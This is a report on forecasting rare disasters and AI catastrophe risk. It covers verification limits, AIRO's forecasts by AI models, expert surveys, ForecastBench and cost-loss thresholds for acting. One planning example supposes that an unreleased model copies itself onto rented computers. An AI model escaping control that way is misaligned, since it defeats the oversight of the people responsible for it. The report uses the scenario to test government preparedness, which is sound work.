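Suppose one expert puts the chance of a certain disaster at 0.5% a year and another at 2%, so that only the second estimate would set off a trigger at 1%. Fifty years without a disaster would do little to show which expert was right. The chance of 50 such years is 78% if the risk is 0.5% a year and 36% if it is 2%, so the record favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. It would take nearly 150 years without a disaster before a 2% risk looked implausible by the usual statistical standard (a chance below 5%). At a risk of 0.5% a year, ten disasters would take about 2,000 years to accumulate.

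The Brier score doesn't help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the true risk is 0.5% a year, a forecaster who always says so can expect a score of 0.004975 and one who always says the risk is zero can expect 0.005, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

Checking discrimination is harder still, because it requires actual disasters to see whether the forecast rose before them. Even with 51 tornadoes, Finley's measured hit rate of 55% has a 95% range of about 41% to 68%, treating each tornado as independent. With three hits out of five events, the range would be about 23% to 88%.

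Because catastrophes are rare, forecasters may be judged only on the ones that happen, which favours those who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. An "ideal" forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large fixed amount to every one of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

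### Substitutes for a long record

A weather service can run today's computer model on the weather of past decades and get years of forecasts at once. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts does this for the previous 20 years. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) uses the results to establish what counts as extreme in the model's forecasts for each place and time of year.

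Such reruns overstate a model's accuracy if they use information that nobody had at the time. The hurricane centre's simple track model has substantially lower errors when run on the corrected storm records compiled afterwards than on the data available during the storm, so Cangialosi and colleagues use the real-time version for comparison. Testing a model on the same events used to tune it also overstates its accuracy. *Radar Maxima* avoided this by training its system on data from December 2010 to December 2023 and testing it on 2024, but one year contained too few heavy downpours for firm conclusions. Human experts can't rerun their forecasts, because they know what happened.

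*Pooling across places.* A flood that comes once a century in one valley comes about once a year somewhere among a hundred valleys, so pooling the valleys gives more events to test a forecast against. But if one storm floods thirty of them, that is closer to one test than to thirty. Pooling can also make forecasts look skilful when they aren't. Suppose a wet valley floods in 20% of weeks and a dry one in 1%. A forecaster who gives those same percentages every week can't tell when either valley will flood, yet the forecasts show a skill of about 10% when measured against the pooled average of 10.5%.

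A pooled average can also hide large differences. Finley's overall precision was 28%, but it was 14% in March and 44% in April. Quality may depend on local instruments too. The hurricane centre's track forecasts are more accurate when US watches or warnings are in force, probably because aircraft are then measuring the storm. A country without such aircraft shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Researchers may also relax the definition of an extreme to get enough cases. Ben Bouallègue tests forecasts across Europe on rainfall with a local "return period of 20 years", but this means the wettest 5% of days for that place and time of year. Any one place would have four or five such days in an average summer. Forecasting them well is weak evidence that a system can forecast a once-in-a-lifetime flood.

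*Using more frequent, related events.* Forecasters can build up a record on minor floods or near misses, much as Abaluck would test AI forecasters on benchmark scores and small security incidents. However, skill on these events may not carry over to severe ones. With hurricanes, the centre predicts the paths of strong storms better than those of weak ones, but sudden strengthening, which produces some of the most dangerous storms, remains one of its biggest forecasting problems. In 2025, when such episodes were unusually common in the Atlantic, its wind-speed errors there were 40–50% above the five-year average at lead times from 60 hours to five days. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes testing calibration separately for extremes to find out whether forecasters give them too high or too low a probability, though this still requires some extremes to test on.

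### What to demand before relying on a forecast

Before a forecast can release money or allow a regulator to stop a project, the designer of the system should ask for:

- Every past forecast, recorded before the outcome, including those for quiet periods. The rules for what counted as an event should also date from before the outcome. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton asked for this in 1889, to keep "personal judgment or bias" out of the results.
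- Calibration near the trigger, with the number of cases behind it. Good calibration at 60% is little comfort if the trigger is 5%.
- Skill at the lead time the action needs, compared with the base rate and with the simplest rule that could replace the forecast. If an evacuation takes three days, skill at 12 hours is irrelevant.
- The hit rate, false alarm rate and precision together, each with its range of uncertainty.
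- A test on events that played no part in building the forecast, using only the information available at the time.

No forecasting record can meet these requirements for a disaster with a 0.5% chance each year. The designer can still ask how accurately the forecasters predicted related events, why that accuracy should extend to this one, and how much independent estimates differ. If the estimates range from 0.5% to 2%, whether a 1% trigger is met will depend on which forecasters the agency asked. A forecast this uncertain is a reasonable basis for a review or cheap precautions, but not for automatically halting a project.

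## How well AI risk can be forecast

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can check forecasts of one against past cases. Several groups still publish probabilities. An agency that wanted to tie a response level to these probabilities would have to establish what outcome each one refers to and decide how far to trust forecasters whose track records are on other questions.

### Forecasts made by AI models

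The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in September 2026. The dashboard uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one model per family. The index combines results from many tests of AI ability. At launch the four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

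The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. For an AI-caused catastrophe, AI must be the proximate (most direct) cause. The models gave these forecasts on 10 September 2026:

| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
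| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Almost all of the 0.47% falls after the first year, so a trigger based only on the next 12 months would show very little risk, even if the models projected that the danger would grow quickly soon afterwards.

The models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe also vary, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Newer models will replace these four as they overtake them on the index, so the headline figure could change even if the risk stayed the same.

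AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the pace of AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then repeats its risk forecast assuming the score reaches a level that the model gave a one-in-four chance of exceeding. With this faster growth, the forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Agreement among AI models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered that question in an earlier survey, their median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably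 reproduce what people have written, including published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's models can also look up other people's forecasts on the web.

### What each percentage refers to

Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 6% are answers to different questions. Kauk asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Humanity losing control of its future and 10% of people dying could each happen without the other.

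The institute's panel of human experts answered a question much closer to AIRO's. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, they gave the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the medians:

| Deadline | Overall | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
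|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The experts' overall estimate for 2050 is a third of AIRO's, but their estimate assuming rapid progress is close to AIRO's. Some of the gap may therefore come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress, rather than about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

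Severity makes a much larger difference. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI* summarises another survey, in which 272 experts considered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimates for 2025–2030, shown in a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), range from 12.8% for harm from false information to 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

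Prominent individuals often give much higher figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings disaster. Scribner lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The meaning of a person's figure can also change when others repeat it. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute cites him as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

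| Forecaster | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other criteria | 2030 | 12.8–21.5%, depending on the type of risk |
| Expert panel | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | At least 10% of people die | 2050 | 6% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
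| 241 AI models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", not defined | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | "Catastrophic outcome" or extinction, depending on the report | Unclear | 10–25% |

Some of these disagreements are real. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than the death of 10% of people by 2050, so anyone who gives extinction by then a 20% chance must put the chance of that many deaths at least ten times higher than the expert panel's 2%. But a 20% chance that people eventually lose control of AI could be consistent with the panel's estimate. Hinton doesn't claim any precision, and told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

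### The record on ordinary questions

The institute's main argument for trusting AIRO is that AI systems now do well on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of how accurately they predict real events. The test's questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records, and from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute compares the systems' scores with those of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

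Superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). In June 2026 Abaluck judged the best models to be about as accurate as the median public participant in ForecastBench, but worse than superforecasters. No people had answered ForecastBench's questions since 2024, so Abaluck linked the 2024 results to the later ones through two older models that had both taken part in six rounds in 2025.

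A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. They may differ from Abaluck's result partly because Abaluck looked at single models, while Cassi's system gathers news and combines several models' forecasts.

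Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although they are known to do better in teams, and seldom updated their forecasts. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. A high rank on these questions may therefore mean only that a system stayed close to the price.

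A newer comparison supports the view that AI systems forecast about as well as people, at least on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier results as evidence of a large human lead, which has since disappeared. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

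### Why skill may not carry over to catastrophes

For ordinary questions, forecasters can start from a market price or from how often something has happened before. An AI catastrophe has no past frequency, and a prediction market on one would be a poor guide because traders might wait decades for a payout and might not live to collect it.

Forecasters with equally good records can disagree widely about catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Yet their estimates of existential risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten.

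Debate doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement about AI risk. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds, but neither group changed its estimate much.

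AI models also tend to forecast poorly when something grows fast and then stops. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models data from the early weeks of measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for a range of possible case numbers. More capable models tended to forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead, because they projected the early growth too far and set the top of the range too high. The same happened with house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

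Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. Merrill and colleagues found that, in a simulated strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but made worse long-range forecasts of quantities. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

Models do not always overestimate extremes, so an agency cannot correct their forecasts simply by lowering them. *ForecastBench-Sim (2026)*, which also tests models on simulated worlds, reports that they set the top of the range too low at long horizons. It warns that good calibration overall is a poor guide to calibration on rare events. A forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on whether another period of rapid growth will continue, and nobody yet knows whether to raise or lower a model's figure.

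### Biological risk and a missed date

In 2025 the institute published a study of how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the forecast for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability, and for some of these with safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

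| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the two measures together to remove most of the added risk. They assumed the safeguards would work as intended, and the study didn't test either one in practice.

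Most survey participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' headline forecast put the risk at 0.3%, but they put it at 1.5% once AI had this ability. An agency with a 1% trigger that relied on the headline forecast would not have acted, even though AI already had the ability.

The true risk was not necessarily 1.5%. An expert told to assume that AI had mastered virology years early might also have assumed that it was advancing quickly in other ways, so the test result alone may not account for the whole increase. Even so, the agency would have done better to ask for forecasts under several assumptions about capability and then check which assumption had come true. It would then have known from the virology test to switch from the first forecast to the second.

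### Forecasts of AI progress

Capability forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Some of the researchers thought this too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on that test at the time, solved about 81%. A miss of six points is fairly good for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, but the method gave much less precise forecasts for harder work. Its 95% range for when agents would match human experts at AI research tasks ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

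The AI Futures Project, a group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has changed its forecasts several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose over its entire staff of human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

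In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the project's forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

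Even a good forecaster will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 4% chance, and METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. But the surprise was about the pace of AI progress, which matters a great deal for catastrophe forecasts. The expert panel's figure for 2030 is about twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and the panel gave its forecasts months before METR's estimate. An agency using the panel's 0.3% in December 2026 would be relying on expectations about AI progress that may already be out of date.

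### Planning without probabilities

Errors like these have led some researchers to argue that governments shouldn't base their plans on such probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst on the list. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. British planners also leave out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. AIRO's forecast of 0.01% for the next 12 months is ten times that minimum probability, but the two-year limit would exclude most of the danger AIRO forecasts.

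The researchers propose starting from a wide range of scenarios and working out what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to shut those computers down. Officials can check now whether anyone has these abilities, regardless of how likely the scenario is. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 government abilities and judged that all but one of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis. Coordination within government and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the prioritization methods they tried. They treat these results as illustrative because no more than two people rated any ability.

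*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the website of OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy arm, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments must either act on little evidence or wait for conclusive evidence and risk acting too late. The paper recommends making society more resilient by reducing its weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course. For instance, a hospital that can work without its computers is better protected against a cyberattack whether or not AI made the attack more likely.

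*Dark Speculation (2025)* raises the possibility that people may be unable to list all the AI-related events that matter, let alone give each a probability. AIRO's broad question covers unforeseen disasters in principle, since it counts any AI-caused event that kills enough people, but the models have no evidence about dangers nobody has imagined.

The usual reply is that any decision about when to act implies a probability. Suppose a $1 billion vaccine programme would prevent $500 billion in losses if a particular disaster happened. On cost alone, the programme is worth paying for only if the chance of needing it is above 0.2%, so a government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. As Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could ask them to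 do the same for AI.

Choosing scenarios involves judgements about likelihood too. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios once used for US emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities towards terrorist attacks. They try to avoid this by covering different combinations of features, such as whether the harm is intended. But they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios still implicitly weights the results, and that adding explicit weights would again require prediction. They also say that their method can't be used to decide when a government should act.

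The reply shows that officials have to judge likelihood, but their judgements may still be inaccurate. Some decisions need only a rough estimate. If credible estimates of the disaster's likelihood in the vaccine example ranged from 0.5% to 5%, the programme would be worth buying anywhere in that range, so forecasters wouldn't need to agree. But if pausing a laboratory's work made sense only above 2%, the same range would be too wide to decide whether to pause. Planning for resilience wouldn't settle that decision either, because a society can't recover from extinction.

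## Setting the probability at which to act

The vaccine programme was worth buying if the chance of disaster was above 0.2%, because its $1 billion cost was 0.2% of the $500 billion it would save. Dividing a precaution's cost by the loss it would prevent gives the probability above which it is worth taking, whether the precaution is moving sandbags or pausing a laboratory's work. This threshold is easy to calculate for floods, but for a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people, it depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well.

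### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a shopkeeper by a river can pay a cost *C* to move the stock upstairs. If a flood comes while the stock is still on the ground floor, the shopkeeper loses *L*. When the chance of a flood is *p*:

- Moving the stock costs *C*, whether or not the river floods.
- Leaving it costs *pL* on average.

Moving the stock is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

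The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If moving stock costs a shopkeeper $2,000 and a flood would ruin $40,000 of it, the ratio is 5%, and the shopkeeper should move the stock whenever the chance of a flood is above that.

Many precautions prevent only a share *e* of the loss. The shopkeeper then pays *C* and still loses (1 − *e*)*pL* on average, so the threshold becomes

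*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If water would still reach half the stock upstairs, the threshold doubles to 10%.

Each action has its own threshold, which is the reason for having several response levels. The same shopkeeper might clear the drains at a 1% chance of flooding because that costs very little. Thresholds also differ between people, so a forecaster who issues one yes-or-no warning has in effect chosen a cost-loss ratio for everyone who receives it.

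Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this analysis to Anders Ångström in 1922, while *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) credits the cost-loss model to Thompson in 1952. Allan Murphy connected the model to the Brier score in 1966, and Richardson took it up in the late 1990s at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson and Tim Palmer wanted a simple way to show how people could use a forecast with a range of possible outcomes to make decisions.

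Richardson lists some cost-loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions:

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Protecting raisins while they dry | 0.03 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

All of these probabilities are low. A raisin grower who protects the crop at a 3% chance of rain will usually see no rain, but will still save money over the years.

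### How much a forecast is worth

A forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions than people could make without it. Someone who knows only the base rate has two sensible policies, always acting or never acting, and can pick the cheaper one. Relative economic value, which Richardson set out in the memorandum *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), measures how far a forecast improves on that choice. It is 0 if the forecast saves nothing and 1 if it saves as much as a perfect forecast would:

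value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) ÷ (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

Let *a* be the cost-loss ratio, *b* the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Richardson's formula is then

value = [min(*a*, *b*) − *f*(1 − *b*)*a* + *hb*(1 − *a*) − *b*] ÷ [min(*a*, *b*) − *ab*].

The term min(*a*, *b*) is the smaller of *a* and *b*. Always acting costs *a* per occasion and never acting costs *b*, both as shares of the loss *L*.

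Take a port where a damaging storm arrives on 2% of days and costs $100,000 if the port is unprotected. The forecaster has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 days there are 20 storms, and the forecaster issues 65 warnings, of which 16 are hits and 49 are false alarms. The port's total costs depend on how much it pays to protect itself for a day:

| Cost of protection | Cost-loss ratio | Without a forecast | With this forecast | With a perfect forecast | Value |
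|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.003 | $300,000 (always protect) | $419,500 | $6,000 | −0.41 |
| $2,000 | 0.02 | $2,000,000 (either policy) | $530,000 | $40,000 | 0.75 |
| $10,000 | 0.10 | $2,000,000 (never protect) | $1,050,000 | $200,000 | 0.53 |
| $30,000 | 0.30 | $2,000,000 (never protect) | $2,350,000 | $600,000 | −0.25 |

The forecast helps a port only when its cost-loss ratio is between about 0.004 and 0.246. After a warning, the chance of a storm is 16 ÷ 65, or 24.6%, which is the forecaster's precision. Without a warning, it is 4 ÷ 935, or 0.4%. A port with a ratio of 0.30 should act only when the chance is above 30%, so it should not act even after a warning. A port with a ratio of 0.003 should act whenever the chance is above 0.3%, so it should act even without a warning.

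A forecast is most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Its value is then the Peirce score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley's tornado forecasts scored 0.523, so they could have saved people with that cost-loss ratio 52% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them. His forecasts were useful for any precaution with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.9% and 28%.

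The range of cost-loss ratios for which a forecast is useful moves down as events become rarer. If storms hit the port on 0.2% of days and the forecaster's hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, the forecast would help only for ratios between about 0.04% and 3.1%. Its highest possible value would still be 0.75, but only for very cheap precautions. Waters, Chen and Owens (2026), in *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions*, found a similar problem in forecasts of electrical currents high above the polar regions, a sign of solar disturbances that can affect satellites and power systems. With their basic model, value fell and the useful range narrowed as events became more extreme. This decline isn't inevitable, because a model that also used measurements of turbulence in the solar wind stayed useful up to about the same cost-loss ratio at every severity.

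A forecast can also be valuable despite low Brier skill. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2%. Their Brier skill was only 6%, but their value reached about 0.6 for people with low cost-loss ratios. The Brier skill score equals the overall value for a hypothetical group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and most of those ratios are far above the ones Richardson lists. A designer who knows the cost of the planned action should therefore calculate the forecast's value at that action's cost-loss ratio. Price and colleagues do this for relief supplies that cost a twentieth of the harm a heatwave would do to an unprepared population. At that ratio, one-day forecasts of extreme heat from GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's conventional forecasts.

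### Choosing the wrong threshold

People who receive a probability still have to choose the threshold at which they act, and a poor choice can waste a good forecast. Clara, the calibrated flood forecaster from the earlier example, never says more than 40%, while Boris says 60% before every flood and 40% in every other week. These are the values of their forecasts to the shopkeeper, whose cost-loss ratio is 5%:

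| | Shopkeeper acts at 5% | Shopkeeper acts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.44 | −1.11 |
| Boris | 0 | 1 |

The rule works as it should with Clara's forecasts. A shopkeeper who waits for her to forecast a 50% chance of a flood never moves the stock and loses $400,000 in ten floods, twice the cost of moving it every week. Boris's badly calibrated forecasts save nothing at a threshold of 5%, but they save as much as perfect forecasts at any threshold between 40% and 60%.

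Ben Bouallègue and colleagues call a forecast's value at the best threshold its potential value. It can't be negative, because the user can always ignore the forecast. The value people actually get is often lower. CAWCR gives several reasons: conditions may change after the user chooses a threshold, the record used to choose it may be too short, or the probabilities may be unreliable. All of these apply to rare disasters. Anyone reporting a forecast's value should therefore give it for the threshold an agency will actually use.

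A fixed threshold can also fail because the values a forecast tends to reach depend on lead time. Ben Bouallègue examined ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index, which compares a forecast with the usual weather for that place and time of year. The index tends to reach high values only when uncertainty is small, usually shortly before the event. Six days before the rain that flooded parts of Belgium and western Germany in July 2021, it showed at most a weak signal over those areas. The signal was strong by the day before, but an agency that waited for a high value would have lost most of the possible lead time. An index Ben Bouallègue proposes was already high six days ahead, but over much of western and central Europe, so acting on it then would have meant many false alarms.

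### Applying the rule to a catastrophe

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. The event it forecasts would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people. If a government assumes that preventing each death is worth $1 million, the loss is $820 trillion, and

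0.01% × $820 trillion = $82 billion.

Preventing the catastrophe completely would thus be worth up to $82 billion a year. That is a modest $10 for each person alive to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from it in the coming year.

No known measure would remove the whole risk, though, and the other two inputs are uncertain as well:

| Annual chance | Share prevented | Value per life | Worth up to, per year |
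|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | $1 million | $82 billion |
| 0.01% | 10% | $1 million | $8.2 billion |
| 0.01% | 1% | $1 million | $820 million |
| 0.001% | 10% | $1 million | $820 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | $1 million | $82 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | $10 million | $820 billion |

The spending limit is proportional to each input. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If each life is valued at $1 million, full prevention over the whole period would be worth $656 billion if progress is slow and $8.2 trillion if it is rapid.

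The share of the risk that a measure would prevent gets the least attention, although it matters as much as the probability. A 5% chance of disaster doesn't justify spending anything on a measure that would make no difference. A pause in AI development is especially hard to assess, because it may only postpone the danger. If a laboratory stops for six months and then resumes the same work in the same way, the risk this year falls but the total risk may barely change. The pause reduces the total risk only to the extent that people use the time to make the work safer.

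Small differences in the forecast can also reverse the decision. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the risk. Its threshold is $10 billion ÷ (10% × $820 trillion), or about 0.012% a year. The programme fails the test at AIRO's 0.01% and passes at 0.013%, a difference far too small to check against past cases.

How an agency combines several forecasts can matter more than any of these differences. If four equally trusted forecasters put the annual chance at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01% and 1%, their median is 0.01% but their mean is about 0.26%. Using the mean instead of the median raises the limit on spending from $82 billion to about $2.1 trillion. The cost-loss rule requires the mean, because the average loss depends on it. AIRO reports the median, which protects the headline figure from one badly mistaken model but also discards a high estimate that only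 one model produces, even if that estimate is right. An agency should decide how to combine forecasts before it sees them, because otherwise it could pick the method that gives the answer it wants.

### Very large losses

As the possible loss grows, the probability that justifies acting shrinks towards zero. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, a loss of $8.2 quadrillion at $1 million each. A $1 billion measure that would certainly prevent it would be worth buying if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 8.2 million. If the government also counted a trillion people who might live in the future, the threshold would fall to one in a billion. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, yet the first would just justify the measure and the second would be a thousand times too small. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging",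 in which a stranger can justify demanding anyone's wallet by threatening a large enough disaster, however implausible the threat.

One response is to ignore all risks below some minimum probability. British planners do something like this when they leave out new risks with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. A minimum keeps them from planning for fanciful risks, but it also excludes unlikely disasters with very large losses. A disaster that would kill 820 million people and has a yearly chance of just under 1 in 100,000 represents an average loss of about $8 billion a year, but planners with that cut-off would spend nothing on it.

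A better response is to count the dangers that come with the precaution. Suppose a measure prevents a share *e* of the risk but adds a probability *q* of an equally bad disaster by another route. A pause in one country, for example, might hand the lead to a more careless developer elsewhere. The measure is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*C*/*L* + *q*)/*e*.

This threshold never falls below *q*/*e*, however large *L* becomes. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk and adds a 0.001% chance of disaster, it makes sense only when the original risk is above 0.01%. When *L* is very large, the financial cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the measure removes more risk than it adds. That comparison is difficult, but a stranger with an implausible threat can no longer justify action just by making the threatened disaster bigger.

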